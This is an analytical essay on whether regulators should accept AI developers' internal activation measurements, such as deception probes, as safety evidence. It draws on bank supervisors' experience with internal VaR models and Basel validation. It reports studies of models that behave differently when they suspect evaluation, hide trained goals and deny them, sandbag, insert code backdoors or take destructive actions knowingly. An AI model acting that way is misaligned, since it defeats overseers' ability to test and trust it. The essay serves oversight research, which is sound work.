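# Should regulators accept safety evidence computed from developers' own internal measurements?

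## Internal measurements at banks and AI developers

Banks have to hold a financial cushion against losses, and since the late 1990s many large banks have used risk models they built themselves to calculate part of it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to take measurements inside their models and publish the results as evidence that the models are safe. Whether regulators should accept such evidence, and on what terms, is unsettled, but bank supervisors have about thirty years of experience with a similar arrangement.

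Two hypothetical cases show the similarity. A bank tells its supervisor (the public authority that oversees it) that its trading book (the securities, currencies and derivatives it holds to trade) should lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. An AI developer tells an oversight body (an outside organisation that checks AI developers) that it ran a detector over the inner workings of its new model during 20,000 test conversations and found no sign of deception. In each case, the party that did the calculation gains from a good result. A lower loss figure lets the bank hold less capital against the same trading book, and finding no sign of deception helps the developer release its model on schedule. This is a problem even if nobody lies, because both calculations involve many defensible choices and the people making them know which answer their employer would like.

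### Activations and probes

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The network turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the lists from the layer before, and the last layer predicts the next fragment. The numbers in between are the model's activations. There are a great many of them, and no engineer decided what any one of them should stand for.

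A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from those numbers. To build one for deception, a developer might collect some texts in which the model states falsehoods and others in which it answers honestly, record the activations at one layer for each text, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. In the simplest version the classifier is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

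Here the a's are activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until deceptive texts score high and honest ones low. The developer then picks a threshold and treats any later conversation that scores above it as a sign of deception. So "the probe found no sign of deception" means that no conversation scored above the developer's threshold, using a classifier trained on examples the developer picked. That can still be good evidence if the probe is right often enough.

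An activation-based claim is a safety statement that rests on measurements like these. The claims of this kind that a regulator would most like to believe are usually absence claims, which state that a model lacks some property. Developers already make absence claims in public, though not always from activations. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models the report covers. The phrase roughly means that a model's aims conflict badly with its developer's across most situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the claim with its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, and its knowledge of how it trained these models.

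### Value-at-risk and capital requirements

A bank funds itself mostly with deposits and other borrowing, which it must repay even if its investments lose money. Capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A capital requirement is the minimum capital a bank must have, based on its measured risk. Bankers generally consider capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they have a reason to want a lower requirement.

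Value-at-risk, or VaR, measures risk as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. To estimate a one-day VaR at the 1% level, a bank can take past movements in market prices, calculate how each would affect its current positions, and find the loss that only 1% of the outcomes exceed. If daily results follow a bell curve around zero, the VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation, so a trading book with a standard deviation of $4.3 million would have a VaR of about $10 million. VaR does not measure how large losses are on days when they exceed it, and a loss on one of those days could be $11 million or $500 million.

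Turning a VaR into a capital requirement takes a few more steps. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) set them out. (The Committee, now spelled Basel, brings together bank supervisors from major economies.) Banks had to compute VaR every day at the 1% level, from at least one year of price history, for a price shock equivalent to ten days of trading. The requirement was then

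capital = the higher of yesterday's VaR and 3 × the average VaR of the last 60 business days

If the bank's one-day figure holds steady at $10 million, multiplying it by the square root of ten, a common shortcut for converting a one-day figure to a ten-day one, gives about $31.6 million. Tripling that gives a requirement of about $95 million. If the bank's model understates risk by a fifth, the requirement falls by about $19 million.

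### Why supervisors accepted internal models in 1996

The Basel Committee first proposed a standardised approach, in April 1993, under which every bank would apply a formula set by the regulator. The industry criticised the proposal as inflexible, as FX Markets reported in *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. Banks asked to use the models they already ran in-house. A bank's own risk model, used with its supervisor's permission to set its capital requirement, is called an internal model. The Committee agreed to allow internal models in a draft of April 1995 and issued the final text in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997. American agencies went further, and their final rule in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) required any institution with significant market risk to measure it with its own VaR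 model.

One argument for the change was that internal models tracked risk more closely. A fixed formula sets charges by type of position and handles offsetting holdings poorly, while an internal model can estimate what happens to the whole portfolio at once. There was disagreement over how far to trust that estimate. The 1995 draft would have made banks calculate VaR separately for interest rates, exchange rates, shares and commodities and add up the results, which assumes that the bad days in all four markets always coincide. The final version let banks count the correlations between markets if the supervisor was satisfied that the bank measured them soundly. The Committee expected this to encourage banks to diversify.

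Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basle Committee disagreed. It called internal models "a valuable starting point" but listed several flaws: extreme price movements are more common than the bell curve implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, end-of-day figures leave out trading within the day, and many models value complex instruments by simplified methods. The multiplier of three was meant to cover such errors. The Committee gave models less credit for risk specific to a single issuer, such as the default of a company whose bonds the bank holds, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this risk for debt securities. A modelled charge for it could not fall below half of the standardised one.

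The other argument concerned incentives, since a fixed formula requires the same capital from a bank that measures its risk well as from one that measures it badly. The 1996 rules tied the use of internal models to standards for risk management, which the Basle Committee (1996) described in a press release that December as a way to reinforce banks' own efforts. Under the 1995 draft, a bank's multiplier would already have risen if its model performed poorly against actual results. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) reports that many who commented on the draft stressed the need for strong incentives to keep improving the models, and the final version spelled out how the increase would work. The weakness of this argument is that the rules gave banks a reason to improve their models but also a reason to prefer models that produced low risk estimates,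 and outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a given revision.

### Why oversight bodies want evidence from inside models

For AI models, a behavioural test is the equivalent of the crude but public method. An evaluator gives the model a task, perhaps with an opportunity to cheat, and watches what it does. The evaluator only needs to be able to send inputs and read outputs. However, a model that can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during the test.

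The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. One result was that, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted on it, but it leaves evaluators with almost no runs without the thought to compare with the rest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI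 is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from near-zero evaluation awareness to close to American levels within a few months.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes what it does, though not always in the direction one would expect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the older model o3 in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

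A small recent test gave a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The share fell to 7% when an added line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the share from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and these figures come from a single environment. The test is relevant to AISI's finding because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

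A larger comparison from inside OpenAI seems to conflict with this finding. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also named what the benchmark measured. If so, the results depend on the model's guess about the purpose of a test. That is harder for a regulator to correct for than a steady bias. An evaluator could adjust for tests that always overstated safety by the same amount, but here the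 size and direction of the error depend on a guess that can differ from one test to the next.

A model's guess that it is being tested need not appear in anything it writes, which is the main reason to look inside. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which used probes and a tool that puts activations into words. The analysis found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. If those readings are right, someone with only the transcripts would have missed most of the cases. Anthropic also damped the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, and then saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An outside tester cannot repeat either exercise without white-box access, which means access to a model's weights (the numbers that training fixes)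 and activations. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to activations and argues that training suppresses them less easily than it suppresses outward behaviour. Apollo is an evaluator that would benefit from this access, and it offers no experiment to support that claim, but the case for looking inside does not depend on it.

Developers' internal measurements can reflect badly on their own models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals go through transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The judge scored 43% of transcripts at that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)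 credits the company with a concerted effort to measure the problem, but objects that it reported how often awareness shaped a choice and said little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Outsiders have to ask Anthropic for that information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's own document when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR. In that document, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

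### Claims that meet an outcome and claims that may not

A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) figure is easier to check than a developer's internal measurement because it is a forecast that can be compared with the profit or loss recorded the next day. If the VaR is right, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If losses actually exceed it on 5% of days, there should be about twelve such days. A supervisor can count them, a check bankers call backtesting, without understanding the model.

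A claim that a model has no hidden objective is not a forecast about any particular day. If the claim is true, nothing happens. If it is false, but the objective would show itself only in rare circumstances, then most likely nothing happens either. Suppose an oversight body thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, and that one would have a 1% chance of coming to light in any given year. After a year without incident the estimate should be

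(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 9.9%

A year of good behaviour has moved it by a tenth of a percentage point.

The contrast is only partial. Counting bad days reveals little about how large the worst losses can get, and the Basle Committee conceded in 1996 that models cannot adequately capture the risk of exceptional events. An oversight body with the right access could quickly check some activation-based claims against outcomes, for example by trying a probe for lying on statements the body knows to be false. Checking is hardest when nobody has another way to observe the property, because the first clear outcome may then be the accident that the developer had said was unlikely.

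## What activation measurements can show about a model

A developer that reports a clean probe result could be making any of four claims:

- Separation: the probe scores labelled deceptive examples higher than labelled honest ones.
- Transfer: the probe also works on kinds of input that its training data did not include.
- Influence: the property that the probe reads affects what the model does.
- Absence: the model does not have the property at all.

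Anyone with labelled examples can establish separation by holding some back for testing. Establishing transfer requires further examples from a different source, whose correct answers are known. To show influence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. A claim that a property is absent depends on all of this evidence, as well as a reason to believe that the probe would have responded to the property in whatever form and situation it occurred. Published accuracy figures mostly concern separation and limited kinds of transfer.

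### How researchers build a probe

A medical example shows the steps well because doctors could determine the right answers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues trained probes to recognise patients who needed urgent attention. They used 400 short cases, which physicians had judged as hazardous (144) or benign (256). The researchers ran each case through Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, and recorded the activations at all 28 layers. Each layer produces 3,584 numbers for every fragment of text, and the researchers averaged these across the whole case to get one list per layer.

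At each layer they then fitted a logistic regression, which converts the probe's score into a probability that the case is a hazard:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training such a probe can easily go wrong because a classifier with 3,584 weights can almost always separate 400 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Basu and colleagues penalised large weights to limit this, but testing the probe on cases it has not seen is the more important protection. They split the cases into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every case had a score from a probe trained without it.

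The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning:

AUROC = the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one

Suppose three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples backwards. In the medical study, the AUROC ranged from 0.954 at the worst layer to 0.982 at the best, layer 23.

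Picking the best of 28 layers inflates a probe's score if the same cases are used to choose the layer and test the probe. It hardly matters here, because the worst layer did nearly as well. The choice of layer had more effect in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt a set of older probes. The researchers normally chose the layer that did best on held-back training data. Under that rule, they would have used layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes. To give the older probes their best chance, they instead used a separate set of role-play deceptions, which led them to layers 22 and 36. A developer could defend either rule, and could also try both and report the better result.

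Labels are harder to get for deception than for medicine. A false statement is a lie only if the model in some sense believes otherwise, and nobody can look up what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation contains the fact, for example in a tool's output; the model answers differently once the researchers remove the pressure to lie; or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence that the test models in earlier work may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If they don't, some of the labels are wrong, and the AUROC measures agreement with the researchers' assumptions.

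### False alarms when deception is rare

An AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, but anyone who uses a probe has to set one. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that score above the threshold, and recall is the share of deceptive responses that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.

The best-known figures for deception come from a 2025 study of linear probes by Apollo Research. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the probes achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic concealment scenarios and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probes learned from much simpler material. According to von Klinski and colleagues, one was trained on scientific statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-plays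 in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. This is a good result, showing that the probes can separate deceptive responses from others and that this ability transfers to some extent beyond the training material.

A 1% false-positive rate is still a problem if deception is rare. Suppose that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive and that a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Among a million responses:

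100 deceptive × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 honest × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% with no loss of recall. The probe may still be worth running, since reading ten thousand transcripts is much less work than reading a million. A response that raises no alarm is very probably honest (about 1 in 200,000 of these is deceptive), but this was already very probable before the probe was run.

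The same arithmetic applies to the developer that ran its probe over 20,000 test conversations and found no sign of deception. With a 1% false-positive rate, 20,000 honest conversations should produce about 200 false alarms. To get none, the developer must have used a much stricter threshold or much easier conversations than those behind the 1% figure. A stricter threshold also misses more deception, so the developer cannot claim 95% recall for this test. The clean result is weak evidence unless the developer also reports the recall at the threshold it used.

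In their main comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the test's own harmless steps. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it fixes the false-positive rate at 1% on that test. On other traffic, the same threshold could give a rate of 0.1% or 5%.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Held-out test data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so the test cannot show whether the probe has learned the property or something that happens to accompany it in that data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two truth probes scored perfectly on held-out examples where the model was following honest instructions. On one set of trials of a different kind, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

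Testing a probe on a new topic may not be enough to show that it detects lying. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history, with 12 facts per subject. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately looked for such shortcuts. They had three language models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight earlier probes on the answers. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that test, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put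 true and false answers after the same character instruction, one of Apollo's probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44, another from 0.94 to 0.82, and a probe based on asking the model whether it lied fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Von Klinski and colleagues, for safety reasons, count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by default. This includes the answers of a model playing a flat-earther, though one can object that such a model isn't deceiving anybody, so a deception probe has no reason to react. Another of their tests avoids this dispute. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, above "[11]", a wrong answer in the right brackets. Every earlier probe except one did worse than chance on tests of this kind, and that one tended to rank answers in reverse on other tests. The others had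 apparently learned to detect disobedience, which occurs together with dishonesty in most training sets.

Better training data can fix at least some of this. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions whose instructions required a wrong answer, and their new probe reached 0.98 on the shared-instruction test, where true and false answers have the same instruction. They expect other shortcuts to remain. On Gemma 4, another of their models, the probe based on a question about lying passed all three of their shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the shared-instruction test.

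Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly artificial conversations, and trained larger probes that read several layers and many text fragments at once. They tested the probes on AI agents using software tools, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions, and accuracy was still rising when all the training data had been used. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a text monitor did. However, the text monitors were not given the agents' written reasoning, which would probably have helped them. The agents were also following instructions when they misbehaved, and a model that acquires a hidden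 aim through training might have different activations.

### What the activations add to the text

A probe can work on new inputs and still reveal nothing that a careful reader of the transcript would have missed. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this claim. The researchers gave four models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with a hint from the user about the preferred answer. A monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers could check each prediction because they had also run the question without the hint.

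The monitor consisted of extra trained weights that switched on only after the model had answered, so it could read the activations without altering them. One version read the activations from the original run. Three others read activations from the same model processing a changed version of the conversation: a paraphrase, the exact text packed into a single message, or the exact text with an added note that this was a replay. A simple baseline used only how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative. The average AUROCs were:

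| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Exact text with a replay note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Exact text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of preference for the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run always did best, but it beat the strongest of the three altered versions by at most 0.014. Its advantage was often larger on cases where rewording the question changed the correct prediction. The simple baseline did much worse on those cases, by as much as 0.275. If dangerous behaviour depends on small details of a situation, these may be the cases that matter. The study shows that the activations from one run can mostly be replaced with those from a similar run on the same model. It does not show that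 text alone would be enough, because all three altered versions still used the model's own activations.

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, compares activations with text more directly and proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal safety signal helps:

1. Is the model's output, including the probabilities it gives to possible answers, already enough?
2. Is the input already enough for a text classifier trained on the same labels?
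3. Is the signal still there when nobody has asked the model for a verdict?
4. Does the signal work at the attack rate, budget and costs that its users will face?

One of Erramilli's tasks shows how an accurate probe can still lead to poor decisions. An assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, some of which fall outside its permissions, and a controller can block 10% of the requests and send another 10% for review. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B separated permitted from forbidden requests with an AUROC of 1.000. But it ranked forbidden reads as high as forbidden deletions, which do more damage, so the controller used its limited blocks and reviews badly. The average loss was 3.334 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 3.176 of a method that used only the type of action. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the action lowered the AUROC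 to 0.954 but improved the loss to 2.155. A text classifier with the same adjustment reached 2.032, and the model's own preference between "block" and "allow" reached 1.744, almost equal to the 1.740 of perfect knowledge. The probe therefore looks unnecessary here, though Erramilli added the last two comparisons after seeing the first results, which makes them weaker evidence than a planned test.

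Activations helped a great deal in the other task, where monitors had to find programs with a hidden backdoor. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.868 for a text classifier and 0.830 for the model's own suspicion scores. When half the programs were backdoored, all three monitors found as many backdoors as an audit of 2% of the programs could find. When Erramilli reduced attacks to 1% of programs, the probe missed 2.65 attacks on average and the other two missed about 9 each. The results of the third check varied by model. On Qwen2.5-7B the probe did best when nobody had asked the model to judge the code, but on Gemma-2-9B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B it did best right after such a request. Validating a probe on one model therefore does not validate it for that model's successor. The tests also did not include attackers who knew about the probe or tried to evade it.

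Other comparisons are also mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that access to a model's internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. It describes one benchmark, AuditBench, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, in which tools that used only inputs and outputs beat tools that used activations. The argument for using activations is strongest when the transcript does not settle the answer, and regulators are most interested in those cases.

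### Whether the property affects behaviour

Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of such information. In the medical study by Basu and colleagues, a probe separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

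That number overstates the gap. An AUROC is calculated from pairs of cases and the 45% is a share of hazards, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The 45% also came from a keyword search that missed answers recommending urgent care in the third person. The researchers themselves report that a better search raised it to 73%. The probe learned from the physicians' labels, so it may have combined information in the activations in a way that the model never does.

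Their attempts to correct the model are more informative. They tried four ways of pushing the activations towards recognising hazards, one of them on a second model, Steerling-8B, which has built-in medical concepts that people can adjust. They counted how many missed hazards the model then caught and how many correct detections it lost:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
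|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjusting random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 hazard-related features at high values (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 22, high strength (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 23, highest strength (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting the hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. Fixing 20 features, drawn from 3,695 that were statistically associated with hazards, changed nothing. Only strong shifts along the direction from missed to detected hazards gave a net improvement. A random shift at the second-highest strength corrected 3 cases and lost 9, which is some evidence that the direction mattered. The best method still left 76% of the errors in place.

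These results show that a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the information it detects influences the model's behaviour. The model may still use that information, because later layers may undo a change made at one layer. Basu and colleagues explain the features that had no effect in this way. Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness came closer to showing influence, since some kinds of misbehaviour increased after researchers damped the relevant internal patterns.

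Developers already use activation evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It concludes from its analysis of the model's internals that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The recklessness was visible from behaviour, but the internal evidence affects how to interpret it, because a model that registers a rule and breaks it needs a different remedy from one that misunderstood the rule. Since the claim is about something present in the activations, it requires separation and transfer but not influence. It also makes the model look worse, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to overstate it.

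In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are behavioural evidence.

### Absence claims

A further argument for looking inside a model is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a safe model from one that hides an unsafe property well. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives it a formal version. Take one model that is safe everywhere and another that responds identically in every test but differently elsewhere. The probability of any test record D is a product of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses to them, averaged over whatever cues the model has about being tested. If the two models respond identically to every message and cue that can occur in the tests,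 every factor in the product is the same, so

P(D | safe) = P(D | hiding), for every possible D

If clean test results are equally likely whether or not a model has a hidden objective, then by Bayes' rule they don't change the probability that it has one. An oversight body that initially put that probability at 10% would still put it at 10% after a million clean tests.

The proof depends on the assumption that some model matches the safe one in all tests and differs outside them. Santos-Grueiro supports this with a small Llama model, trained to comply when explicit cues show that it is under evaluation and to behave differently without them. This example shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. An oversight body may also have other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model, which can change the starting estimate of 10%.

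Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in tests:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between the two settings, and I measures how much the model can learn from its cues about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005 (in natural-log units), V is at most 0.1. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps. AISI found that a model considered the possibility of evaluation in 96% of test runs, but we can't tell from this how large I is, because a model that had the same thought in real use would learn nothing from it. The limit is also an average over situations, so a model could still behave very differently in rare ones.

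Activations can help tell a model that is hiding a goal from a safe one when their outputs look the same, since the hiding model would have to match the safe one internally too. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with models that they and others had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They asked two such models about the same goal, which only one of them had. Both denied it, and with the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts looked alike, so no reader could have told the lie from the honest answer. A probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. In an earlier attempt at the same problem, Cooney, Africa and Irving had found probes ineffective. A clean result from those probes would have been very weak evidence that a model was safe, and nobody knows how today's probes will compare with next year's.

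The results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. That model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The models' own probabilities of admitting or denying a lie did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. Evidence beyond the transcript was therefore useful, but in this experiment it did not have to come from the activations.

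One of the eight models poses a serious problem for absence claims. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. With free users it behaved like the original model. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials of the goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model acts as a different character with free users, and that this character in a sense does not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe's result was correct because the model was not lying to free users, but the model still had the goal and would have steered the next enterprise customer towards Bird Labs.

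Bayes' rule shows what the difference is worth. Start again with a 10% suspicion that the model has the goal, and suppose that it denies having it and the probe raises no alarm. For an enterprise customer, the suspicion becomes

(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.7%

and for a free user

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 10%

The same probe on the same model gives strong evidence in one case and none in the other. Santos-Grueiro expects this kind of difficulty, noting that researchers have yet to establish whether an internal feature reflects how a model behaves everywhere or only in the situations they tested. Here the researchers knew that the deciding factor was the user's account type, because they had put it there. A regulator examining a new model would not know which situations bring out a hidden goal, so it could not tell which of the two calculations applied.

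## Approving a model before it is relied on

If an oversight body had approved the Bird Labs probe without saying which users it covered, the approval would have been too broad. Bank supervisors approve an internal model for particular trading desks, and a bank must seek approval again before it changes the model significantly.

### What a bank must show

The current conditions are part of the Basel Framework, a set of international standards that national authorities write into their own rules. Under the general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval before it can use an internal model to set capital for market risk, the risk of losses from movements in market prices. To get it, the bank has to meet these conditions:

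1. A risk control unit, independent of the traders, designs and runs the bank's system for managing market risk. It produces daily reports and answers directly to senior management.
2. Another unit, separate from the one that built the model, validates it at the start and at least once a year afterwards.
3. The bank uses the model, or one with the same core design, in its daily risk management. The managers who read the daily reports must have the authority to make traders cut their positions.
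4. The bank nominates trading desks for the model and explains its choice in writing. All other desks use the standardised approach.
5. The bank submits a year of test results.
6. The supervisor judges whether the model has a record of reasonable accuracy and whether enough of the bank's staff understand it. The supervisor may also insist on a period of live testing first.

A separate chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* describes the two tests that produce the test results. One is the backtest. The other, profit and loss attribution, compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model and the bank's own pricing systems each calculate for positions that stay unchanged that day. If a desk holds options and the risk model ignores changes in volatility, the two figures will diverge even in a year without large losses. A desk has to pass both tests to use the model.

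When supervisors approve internal models desk by desk, a bank could pick whichever method gives the lower capital requirement for each desk. Suppose one desk's requirement is $60 million under the internal model and $100 million under the standardised approach, while another's is $90 million and $70 million. Ignoring offsets between the desks, the bank would need $150 million using the internal model for both or $170 million using the standardised approach for both, but only $130 million if it chose the lower figure for each. The rules therefore forbid a bank to leave a desk out of the internal model because the standardised approach would require less capital. A desk that the bank doesn't nominate must also wait at least a year before the bank can nominate it.

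The rule on daily use has a similar purpose. Without it, a bank could keep its more accurate model for running the business and calculate its capital with an unrelated one. The two models may differ in detail, but they must cover the same risk factors.

Many of these conditions concern the bank's organisation because a supervisor cannot check every estimate. The approval therefore depends on whether the independent units have any real power, which is hard to tell from an organisation chart.

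### How validators examine a model

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, was the main American text on validation for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It applied to models of all kinds and divided validation into three parts, each with a fairly clear counterpart in validating a probe.

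A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense. To judge this, validators read the documentation, question the assumptions and compare the design with alternatives. For a deception probe, they would ask why its score should track deception rather than something that accompanies it, such as the disobedience that von Klinski and colleagues found older probes were tracking.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change. It includes controlling the code, so that only approved people can alter it and every change leaves a record. It also includes benchmarking, or comparing the model's results with another model's. A monitor that reads only text would be an obvious benchmark for a probe.

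Outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, compares the model's outputs with what happened. Validators often have no outcome to compare with a probe's output, so they would need cases with known answers, such as deceptions that researchers planted.

SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. It also warned that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. If validators found serious faults, the bank was supposed to reject the model or restrict its use until it fixed them.

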